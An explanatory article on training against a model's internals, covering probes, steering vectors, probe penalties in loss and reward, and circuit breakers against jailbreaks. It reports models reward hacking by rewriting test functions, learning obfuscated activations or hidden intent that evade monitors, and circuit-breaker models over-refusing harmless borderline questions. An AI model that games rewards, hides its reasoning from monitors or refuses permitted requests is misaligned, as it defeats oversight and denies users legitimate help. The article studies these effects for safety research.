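# Safety training on a model's internal representations and the norm against optimizing internals

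## What is the norm against training on a model's internals, and what is it meant to protect?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internals, not just its answers. Many AI safety researchers hold that developers should use interpretability to check a model but not to train it. They worry that a model trained to look good to an interpretability tool may do so even if it has the problems the tool was meant to detect. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this position as common in the field and disputes it. The position has no official wording, and its best-known statements differ in how much they forbid.

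### What there is to read inside a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, that a stack of layers updates in turn. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes f(x) from the current vector x and adds it back, so the vector becomes x + f(x). The function f also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which is how information moves from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

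A model's activations, or internals, are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Its weights are the numbers inside its layers. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same from one text to the next.

A vector with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and much of interpretability rests on the finding that some directions in this space are associated with recognisable properties, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement. A probe is a small classifier that uses such a direction to predict a property from the activations. For a simple example with three entries, suppose a researcher records a model's activations on honest and deceptive answers and fits a linear probe for deception with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a threshold of 1. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds the products. An honest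 answer with activation (0.5, 2.0, 0.25) scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is below the threshold. A deceptive answer with activation (1.0, 2.0, 1.5) scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8, so the probe flags it. Because the second weight is 0, the second entry doesn't affect the score, whatever information it carries.

Researchers can also add a direction to the activations, or subtract it from them, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. Subtracting 1.5 times the probe's direction from the lying activation above gives (0.1, 2.0, 0.3), which scores 0.3. The lower score doesn't establish that the model now tells the truth, so researchers have to read its answers to find out. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* applies the idea to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. An automated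 pipeline writes prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite. The persona vector is the mean activation on the first set of responses minus the mean on the second. To check that the vector represents the trait, Anthropic injects it and watches whether the behaviour changes.

Training changes a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number the developer defines to be high when the model does badly. Gradient descent does this in small steps. For each weight, the algorithm computes the slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight decreases by 0.02. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller set of examples, starting from a model that has already learned to predict text.

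Usually the loss depends only on what the model puts out. The plainest way to train on internals is to add a term that depends on the activations:

total loss = task loss + λ × probe score

where λ sets how heavily the probe counts. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this "interpretability-in-the-loop training" in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), and draws the category wide. The tool may be anything that takes in activations and returns numbers. It could be a linear probe. It could also, in a deliberately impractical example, be a team of people who stop the model after every pass, study its state for a week and rate it for scheming from 0 to 10. All that matters is that the numbers help to set the loss or the reward.

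### The wording of the norm

An early and much-quoted statement of the norm comes from a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2025) is an edited version of that list. In item 27, Yudkowsky writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argues that a developer who optimizes against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

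Suppose a developer adds the toy probe's score to the loss and trains until the prompts that used to produce lies score 0.5. The model may have stopped lying, in which case its activation is (0.5, 2.0, 0.25), as on any honest answer. But it may still lie, with the information that distinguished lies from honest answers moved to the second entry, giving an activation of (0.5, 3.5, 0.25). Both activations score 0.5, so the probe's contribution to the loss is the same in either case, and someone who relies on the probe can't tell which model they have.

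Repetition makes matters worse, on an argument that *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* borrows from natural selection. Interpretability tools catch some bad behaviours and training removes them; further training for capability throws up new ones; the tools catch some of those. After many rounds the behaviours that remain are the ones that no tool detects. (The post goes on to defend a single round of such training with no capability training after it.)

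The norm became widely known through findings on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent. That same month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the norm its popular name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). In his formulation, a model produces an output X by some method M, and an observer analyses M with a technique T. Developers may train on X, but "never [M], never [T]." His reason is that developers rely on T to find out whether the model is misbehaving, and training on T destroys that knowledge where it matters most. M includes both written reasoning and activations, so the rule covers activations too, although findings on written reasoning prompted it.

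Mowshowitz also reads the rule broadly, counting any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or another one in any way as some pressure against the monitor. He acknowledges that few developers could avoid this entirely.

### Interpretability as a test set

The norm builds on a habit that students of machine learning pick up early. Someone who builds a classifier for X-ray images trains it on some of the labelled images and keeps the rest, the test set, out of training. A model can do perfectly on its training images by memorizing them, so only its score on unfamiliar images predicts how it will do in a hospital. If test images get into the training data, the test score rises but no longer predicts this, and nobody can tell from the score alone.

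Nanda says the strongest concern about training on internals is that people hope to use interpretability as a test set. A commenter under the same post wrote that interpretability tools need to be "our held-out test set for alignment". The commenter was objecting to what looked like a plan by Goodfire, an interpretability company, to help leading AI developers train on internals, though Nanda doubted the company had such a plan. In this analogy, a model's visible behaviour is the training set, because developers routinely reward good answers and penalize bad ones, and the reading of its internals is the test set. If the tools find no sign of a problem, that is evidence only to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have failed the check.

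MIRI's list also gives a reason to reserve internals for checking a model, rather than just holding back some behavioural tests. A system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive an observer, even about whether it understands its situation, so watching its behaviour cannot settle what it would want to conceal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes a related comment by Bronson Schoen that internals are causally upstream of written reasoning, which is upstream of the answer. A developer who has trained on answers can still check the reasoning and the internals, but after training on the internals, there is nothing further upstream to check. If the bad behaviour then disappears, an obvious possibility is that the internals have become obfuscated, meaning that the problem persists in a form the tools do not detect.

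The norm therefore protects a source of evidence about the models whose behaviour is least informative. It does not by itself make any model safer. Yudkowsky also says that knowing a system of middling strength is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't planning to.

A test set can become unreliable even if nobody decides to train on it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways a company can accidentally put training pressure on properties it meant to hold out, and that its evaluations can then be radically misleading. Repeatedly using a test set to choose between models also makes it less reliable. A team that tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted its choice to the test, even though it never used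 the test for gradient updates. Beren Millidge, whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes, suggests giving more scrutiny to models that have gone through more rounds of fine-tuning. Millidge would also keep a set of interpretability tools that developers never train against, and abort the whole process if any of them raises an alarm.

People disagree about whether the habit of keeping a held-out measure carries over from X-ray classifiers to model alignment. In the discussion under the same post, one participant argues that only a held-out measure can show whether training has produced good behaviour or well-hidden bad behaviour, and that doing without one is a "break glass in case of emergency" step. The post's author doubts that a held-out measure is as essential here as elsewhere in machine learning. Parents, the author replies, do not often avoid teaching a child how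 to behave in certain situations so that they can use those situations as tests, though the author admits that this is not a clean argument. The comparison does show that holding things back has a drawback, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop the check, because a parent sees the child in thousands of unplanned moments, while a developer has a handful of tools.

### The strict and the narrow version

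The strict version of the norm, as Mowshowitz words it, forbids all training on internals. Byrnes calls the simple argument for it "100% right" about straightforward training of language models. The defence in Byrnes's title concerns a different arrangement, modelled on the human brain. Byrnes allows one exception, for tools good enough to detect any problematic thought, but considers it unlikely to work out.

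The line between outputs and internals is less secure than the strict version of the norm suggests, and it has critics on both sides. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to penalizing bad outputs, the usual way to make chatbots behave, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining faults harder to find. Nanda, who would forbid less than the strict version does, points out that all training optimizes a proxy for what developers want, and that by current convention this is fine for behaviour, bad for the chain of thought, and more trouble than it is worth for internals. Both think the same argument applies to outputs and internals, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

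Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, takes a position between them. In a comment under the same post, he grants that there is no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought. He supports a narrow version of the norm, in which developers keep "SOME held-out test set" for what the model is really thinking and train neither on it nor on "anything remotely similar to it". He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for this test set, but is open to others and would ideally have several.

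Suppose a developer has a deception probe and a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The strict version of the norm forbids any training on the probe. The narrow version allows it if the chain of thought is kept out of training and the monitor does not tend to fail when the probe does. If the developer trained on the probe and then checked the model with a second probe, fitted to the same examples one layer higher, the narrow version would probably forbid this too, because the two probes are so similar.

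An inspector could largely establish from the training code whether a company keeps the strict norm. The narrow norm is harder to check, because it takes experiments to find out which tools fail together and so count as "remotely similar."

### Why safety training is a challenge to the norm

The strict version of the norm applies even to training meant to make models safer, and three safety methods conflict with it. Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations on harmful content become orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones. Latent adversarial training uses an optimizer to perturb the activations in ways that bring out bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite the perturbations. Preventative steering adds the steering vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. In experiments reported in *Persona vectors*, a companion post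 to Anthropic's of the same title, this limited the drift towards the trait with little or no loss of general ability. The post also uses these vectors to find training data likely to bring out the trait, so the same direction is used both to read a model and to train it.

How far each method breaks the norm depends on what counts as training on internals. Nanda counts any use of internals in training, which includes all three methods. Byrnes's definition requires a number computed from activations to feed into the loss or reward, so it covers circuit breakers but not obviously the other two. None of the methods simply penalizes a detector's score, the case Yudkowsky had in mind, but all three shape the model through the activations that an auditor will later want to read. A developer who uses them needs another reason to trust those later readings, while one who follows the strict version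 of the norm gives up whatever protection the methods provide.

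## Which kinds of training put pressure on an interpretability tool?

Training puts pressure on an interpretability tool by favouring weights that improve the tool's reading, even if the model behaves no better. Whether training on internals does this depends on what it optimizes and how the internals enter the calculation.

### Five ways to involve internals in training

One way to train against a probe is to add its score to the loss. Another is to subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes whole responses and training makes those with high rewards more likely. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, researchers have also used probe scores to label preference data. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a model write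 five responses to each toxic comment and trained it to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity score to the one with the highest. This is close to using the probe in a reward, because the score only affects which texts the training favours.

The other three kinds are the safety methods: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT) and preventative steering. None of them uses a detector's score.

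| Kind of training | What training optimizes | Is a detector a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score in the loss | A low task loss and a low probe score on the same text | Yes, directly: the gradient passes through the probe |
| Probe score in the reward | A high average reward, which a high probe score reduces | Yes, indirectly: the score counts, but no gradient passes through the probe |
| Moving activations (circuit breakers) | Low similarity between new and original activations on harmful text | No, but a probe fitted to the original activations may stop working |
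| Perturbing activations (LAT) | Good outputs despite the worst perturbation an optimizer can find | No |
| Temporary vector (preventative steering) | The ordinary fine-tuning loss, computed with the vector added | No, though auditors may use the same vector to read the trait |

A tool may still fail after training marked "no" in the last column. The gradient of a circuit-breaker loss acts directly on the activations, so it can change them as much as a probe loss can. The loss falls when the activations on harmful text move away from their old direction, whatever their new direction. This may break a probe, but only as a side effect, because the loss doesn't favor activations that a particular detector would classify as harmless.

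With LAT and preventative steering, the loss depends only on outputs, and the activations change as a by-product, as they do in all fine-tuning. Preventative steering still affects how far the weights move along the direction that an auditor might read, though no part of the loss favours a low reading. The added vector already supplies the unwanted trait, so the model can fit the training data without its weights learning to produce it.

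### Direct pressure: gradients through the probe

Wehner and Fritz also tried the simplest form of a probe loss. They wanted a model to learn from toxic online comments without becoming more toxic, so they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, with an extra term in the loss. This term was a probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, based on the mean activation at layer 20. They held the probe fixed and set λ to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the probe term raised it to 35%. They ran each version only once, so the three-point difference could be noise.

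For the toy deception probe, the slope of the score with respect to each entry of the activation is the probe's weight on that entry (0.6, 0 or 0.8). Backpropagation works back through the layers from the loss, using these slopes to compute how the loss depends on each model weight that affects the activation. Training then changes each of those weights to lower the score on the same text. A probe loss therefore trains the model to produce a shift similar to steering, where someone subtracts the probe's direction from the activations by hand.

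The ETH and Tübingen study tested how much this matters by making probes the only signal for safety. For each token of a response, its loss is

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful text. The loss reaches zero once the score falls to −1. A second term penalizes the model for drifting from its original predictions on harmless instructions. The researchers applied this to a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and to Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never had much of one.

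Training against a fixed probe moved the activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. When the probe was refitted to the model's current activations after every update, using the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless examples, harmful compliance fell substantially and general ability held up. Refitting the probe evidently makes it harder to lower the score without changing the behaviour. But the new behaviour was odd, because the models rarely refused and often treated a harmful request as a harmless one. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" dish is a very tasty one.

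### Indirect pressure: a probe in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a probe's score reaches the weights by a different route. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y to a prompt, and R(y) the reward for that response. The average reward is the sum of π(y) R(y) over all possible responses. If the rewards are fixed numbers, its slope with respect to the weights, written ∇, is

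∇(average reward) = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute a sum over every possible response. But the slope of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so R(y) ∇π(y) equals π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y), and the sum becomes an average over responses that the model actually writes:

∇(average reward) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

where E means the average over those responses. Developers usually subtract a baseline b from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt. This reduces noise and leaves the expected result the same, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the average of ∇log π(y) is therefore 0. The difference A(y) = R(y) − b is called the advantage, and the result is the policy gradient:

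policy gradient = E[A(y) ∇log π(y)]

A probe penalty makes the reward R(y) = task reward − λ × probe score. The probe score therefore changes the advantage A(y), but the algorithm treats A(y) as a constant and differentiates only log π(y), so no gradient passes through the probe. Responses with high probe scores become less likely, but no term in the formula pushes the model to produce the same response with different activations.

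Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that this kind of estimate needs only sampled values of the reward, not its gradient. The reward could therefore come from Byrnes's imaginary team of human raters. Their ratings could not serve as a probe loss, because that would require backpropagating through the raters' judgments, which is impossible.

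The derivation assumed that the reward for a given response doesn't depend on the weights. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, it does, because new weights can give the same text a new score. Schulman and colleagues also derive the slope for this case, and it has an extra term:

E[A(y) ∇log π(y) − λ ∇score(y)]

The extra term is the gradient that a probe loss uses. Reinforcement learning code normally treats the reward as a constant, which leaves this term out. A developer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the model as it processes the responses, which makes the term exactly zero.

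Either way, training still puts some pressure on the tool. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 3.5 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, and a probe subtracts 3 when it flags an answer as cheating. The model writes sixteen answers: four are correct, eight are wrong, three are cheats that the probe flags, and one is a cheat that it misses. All the cheats fool the grader, so the missed one gets 3.5 and the flagged ones get 0.5 each. The average reward is about 1.44, which gives the missed cheat an advantage of 2.06, the same as a correct answer. Training makes both more likely. Over many rounds, the kinds of cheating that the probe tends to miss can become more common.

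Training that changes a model's responses may also change its activations, since the same weights produce both. Models penalized by a detector during training have sometimes learned to evade that detector.

### Can the training signal reshape what the tool reads?

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* uses a similar distinction to defend some training on internals. Byrnes argues that the human brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must be able to respond to beliefs. But the reward changes only what a person wants. The brain learns beliefs through prediction, so the reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs that triggered it.

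Language models have no such division, which Byrnes calls a huge disanalogy with brains. So the harm from training on internals depends on whether the training signal can reshape the representations that the tool reads. A probe loss on a language model reshapes them as directly as possible.

Byrnes originally wrote that the brain-like arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the tool's faithfulness, then added a footnote on 13 February 2026 saying that even this was oversimplified. Suppose a system's reward includes an anti-deception probe, and the system has two plans for deceiving people, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. No gradient would create the second plan if the system lacked it, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward will make it do so more often. The system might also reach the second plan gradually, through intermediate plans that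 earn some reward. This plan is the missed cheat from the programming example, so Byrnes is in effect conceding that indirect pressure remains.

How much this matters depends on how rare the undetected plan is. A language model gives every text some probability, but training can reinforce only the responses it samples. Suppose training samples a million responses. If the model would produce a certain undetected lie once in a billion responses, training will almost certainly never reward it. If the model would produce it once in a thousand, training will reward it about a thousand times.

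Byrnes still thinks the brain-like arrangement is "much less obviously doomed" than a probe loss on a language model. But he doesn't think it is very robust even in people, whose social instincts often fail to make them kind. Nobody has yet built this arrangement into a language model. A commenter suggested using rewards from interpretability tools to update only the "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs", but conceded that it isn't clear such parameters exist.

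### Rewarding a model with probes on a frozen copy

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the language model achieves part of what Byrnes wants, because training cannot alter the weights that produce the probe's reading. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used a frozen copy to reduce hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

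Checking a model's factual claims usually takes a more capable model with web search. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of claims, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the verdicts. One pair of probes finds the factual claims in a text and estimates which are false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each suspect claim, and another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic. During training, the probes that set the reward run on the activations of the frozen original model as it processes the trained model's output.

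The system as a whole produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model's own writing. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the text while the model was still writing, which seems to make it more careful with later claims, and 13 came from hallucinations that these interventions resolved. The 58% also depends on having the model write 32 candidate interventions for each suspect claim and using the reward probes to help choose one. The same monitoring and inserted interventions reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31% without any training.

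Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check every response.

There was little sign that the model had learned to satisfy the probes without becoming more accurate. It made 63.4 factual claims per response, compared with the original's 63.6, so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, which had not been used to compute the reward because the probes ran on a frozen copy during training. In the single training run they checked, the probes chose good interventions about as often as they did with the original model's activations. The paper concludes that learning the behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but that more optimization might change this.

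Hallucination is a favourable case, because a model that doesn't know a fact can always earn a reward honestly by retracting the claim. Gemini also supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so a mistake it made consistently could have counted as an improvement in the evaluation, though the researchers did check samples of its work by hand.

### Penalizing reward hacking with a probe

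A model reward hacks when it gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the developer intended. Reward hacking is a harder test of a probe because the dishonest response gets as much reward as an honest one and is often easier to find. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built a benchmark for reward hacking in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on programming problems with a grading flaw that let an answer include its own version of the function that tested it. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of training, it successfully hacked the tests in about 79%.

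They then fitted a probe to examples of this hack from problems outside the training set and penalized any answer that it flagged. The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct answer, and no gradient passed through the probe. The model did not learn to hack in any of the three training runs, and the final hacking rate was 0%, though the probe was right about only 80% of answers during training.

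For comparison, they simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping one in ten of the true labels. It did worse than the probe. The model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Perhaps the probe picks up early signs of hacking, but they did not establish this. With only three runs per method, a single bad run accounts for the difference.

The follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), had less encouraging results. It used ten runs per method, trained for twice as long and applied the probe to the activations of the model being trained. In most runs with a plain probe penalty, the model learned to hack. By the end of training, the probe also scored the new model's activations 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the original model's activations on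 the same text. The penalty had affected the weights only through the reward, so indirect pressure can be enough to change a probe's readings.

This time the simulated monitors did at least as well as real ones of similar accuracy. The rewards may explain this. An answer earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and gets a false flag 10% of the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If the monitor's errors are random, no hack can average more than 0.8. But a real probe's errors follow a pattern, and a hack that fits the pattern earns the full 3.5. The probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will keep catching hacks during training.

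The two studies also used different probes. The probe in *Steering RL Training* was trained on examples of the hack itself, and the plain probe in the follow-up on general examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues built a probe from hacks in three of their earlier runs, it suppressed hacking again, though on a somewhat easier set of problems, where hacking is less common anyway. Its readings did not drift in repeats of those three runs, but they drifted by 0.32 in seven runs with the training data in a different order. So a penalty can prevent the behaviour and still make the probe less reliable, which the low hacking rate would not reveal.

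Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but were weakly associated with more drift. Dropping the flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them prevented the drift completely. A dropped answer has no advantage, positive or negative, so flagging it never pushes the weights away from anything. Some models trained this way still learned to hack, as one would expect from the policy gradient. If the developer in the programming example drops the three flagged cheats, the average reward of the other thirteen answers is about 1.65, and the cheat that the probe missed still has an advantage of 1.85.

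## How do circuit breakers work, and how much robustness do they give?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply anyway. Training against one kind of jailbreak tends to leave a model open to others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid this problem by disrupting the internal processing that produces a harmful answer, whatever the input. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan, an AI security company.

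Circuit breakers are a family of methods named after the electrical device that cuts the current when something goes wrong. The rationale is that harmful answers have much in common, even though the jailbreaks that produce them vary endlessly. A model also writes its answer one token at a time, so an attack has to keep working until the answer is finished, and the defence can interrupt it at any token. The main method is representation rerouting.

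### Representation rerouting step by step

Rerouting needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers. Zou and colleagues generated these with an uncensored language model and removed any examples that closely resembled their test requests. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, such as ordinary conversations and questions that sound dangerous but aren't.

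Llama 3 8B already refused most harmful requests, so the researchers made two adjustments to the training data. First, they included harmful answers without the requests that would normally trigger a refusal, because the training has to act on the model's activations while it is complying. This lowered the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model complies with) from 5.8% to 2.5%. Second, they added refusals to the retain set. Leaving the refusals out lowered attack success further, to 0.6%, but it also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.0 to 7.7.

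Next, the method makes two copies of the model. One stays frozen and supplies the original activations. The other gets adapters, small trainable additions to the weights, in every layer up to layer 20. Both copies process the same text, and the loss compares their activations at layers 10 and 20, roughly one third and two thirds of the way through these 32-layer models.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a related defence, suggests why the depth matters. The defence also pushes activations on harmful prompts away from a reference, and the paper tested it at several depths. Applied a quarter of the way through the model, it garbled 12.2% of Mistral's answers to harmless prompts. At 62.5% of the depth, those answers were fine, but up to 20% of attacks on Llama 3 succeeded. Only the middle layer worked for all five models.

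On harmful text, the rerouting loss depends on the angle between the two copies' activations. If h is the frozen copy's activation and h′ the trained copy's, then

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the frozen copy's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. If training has turned the other copy's activation to (5, 0), the cosine is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. Other positions give the following losses:

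| Trained copy's activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (8, −6) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The copies start out identical, so the loss starts at 1. It reaches zero when the activation is at right angles to the original. ReLU keeps the loss at zero beyond that angle, so training doesn't push the activation further. This helps because (−3, −4) lies on the same line as (3, 4), and a later layer could recover the old information by flipping the sign. The loss doesn't depend on the activation's length, so (8, −6) gives a loss of zero even though it is twice as long as (3, 4). In practice, activations often grew much longer on harmful text.

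In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the directions at right angles to the original representation fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. The loss is the same for all of them, so the model may refuse or produce gibberish. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as scrambling the processing of harmful examples to erase all linearly encoded information about them, which is the kind of information a linear probe reads.

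The retain loss is the ordinary distance between the two copies' activations on harmless text. If the frozen copy's activation is (2, 1) and the trained copy's is (2.3, 1.4), the difference is (0.3, 0.4) and the distance is 0.5. Unlike a cosine, this loss also penalizes a change in length. Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) leaves the cosine at 1 but gives a distance of about 2.24.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

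total loss = a × rerouting loss + b × retain loss

a = α(1 − t/2T), b = αt/2T

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. Zou and colleagues used 150 steps, with α = 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 3, the weights therefore start near 10 and 0, are 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5. With a rerouting loss of 0.6 and a retain loss of 0.5, the total at the halfway point is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75, and rerouting accounts for 78% of it. At the end, the same two losses would give 5.5, and rerouting would account for 55%. Training thus concentrates on breaking the harmful processing first, and gives more and more weight to limiting the damage elsewhere. The whole run took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

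The researchers also tried pushing harmful activations towards a random direction, as an earlier method for removing dangerous knowledge had done. On Llama 3, that method's loss did not converge. On Mistral, it cut attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but the model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.5 for the cosine loss.

### Results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using plain requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. For comparison, they included a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against one of the nine attacks.

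| Model | Average attack success | Success of the best attack | MT-Bench | Average on knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against one attack | 31.7% | 68.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B with rerouting | 9.8% | 23.3% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 91.2% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B with rerouting | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 | 68.3 |

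The version of Mistral trained against one attack resisted that attack slightly better than the rerouted model (7.8% against 11.2%), but it did far worse on average and lost much more of its general ability. This supports the view that disrupting harmful processing generalizes better than training on a particular attack. The column for the best attack matters more for security than the average, since an attacker can try several attacks and keep whichever works. Rerouting was a large improvement for its time even by that measure.

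The protection also depends on which harms the developer includes in the circuit-breaker set. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted requests in that category well, but its resistance to other categories depended on how similar they were to the trained one. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime.

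Rerouting also worked for image inputs and tool use. In a model that takes images, it reduced compliance under an image-based attack from 91.0% to 14.3%. In a test of 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools, it reduced Llama 3's compliance from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when the test forced the model to call a tool. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed for either model.

### What happens to harmless requests

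A model can become less willing to answer certain harmless questions even if its general ability scores stay the same. Zou and colleagues tested for this using 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

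*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an independent test published a few days after Gray Swan released the models, reported a much worse figure. On OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original Llama 3 refused 4% of prompts and the rerouted version refused 38.5%.

The two results are compatible because few WildChat requests are borderline harmful, while OR-Bench focuses on borderline requests. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the testers reran the WildChat evaluation and got numbers similar to the original paper's. The tester suspected that the rerouted model reacted too much to individual words. For example, it refused to help someone who was struggling to breathe with Covid and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant thought this explained only part of the model's behavior, because it also correctly refused harmful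 requests in French and ones without any obviously suspicious words.

A third participant questioned whether refusing a request for help installing Python "without unauthorized access" is a flaw. A developer might accept some refusals like this. But the tester noted that they complicate the robustness figures, because the simplest way to refuse more harmful requests is to refuse more requests of every kind. The tester still called circuit breakers a major step forward.

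Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found almost the same side effect on Llama 3 8B. With circuit breakers, refusals on OR-Bench rose from 8% to 36%, and on Mistral from about 4% to 55%. They argue that a question such as how methamphetamine harms the body produces activations close to those for harmful text, so rerouting disrupts both. They added a loss term that makes the activations for refusals orthogonal to those for harmless questions of this kind. On Llama 3, this brought refusals on OR-Bench back to 8% and kept the same protection against the main attack in their tests. On another set of harmless prompts, however, the model trained with the added term still refused 29%, about twice the original model's rate.

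Counting refusals can also miss garbled answers. Wertheizer and colleagues measured how often models answer harmless OR-Bench prompts with garbled text. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 did so 77.1% of the time and Mistral 22.1%, although their MT-Bench scores fell by only 0.18 and 0.01 points. Llama 3's refusal rate on the hardest OR-Bench prompts fell by 48.6 points in this test, presumably because garbled text doesn't count as a refusal. Zou and colleagues had accounted for this in their WildChat test by also counting improbable text as a refusal.

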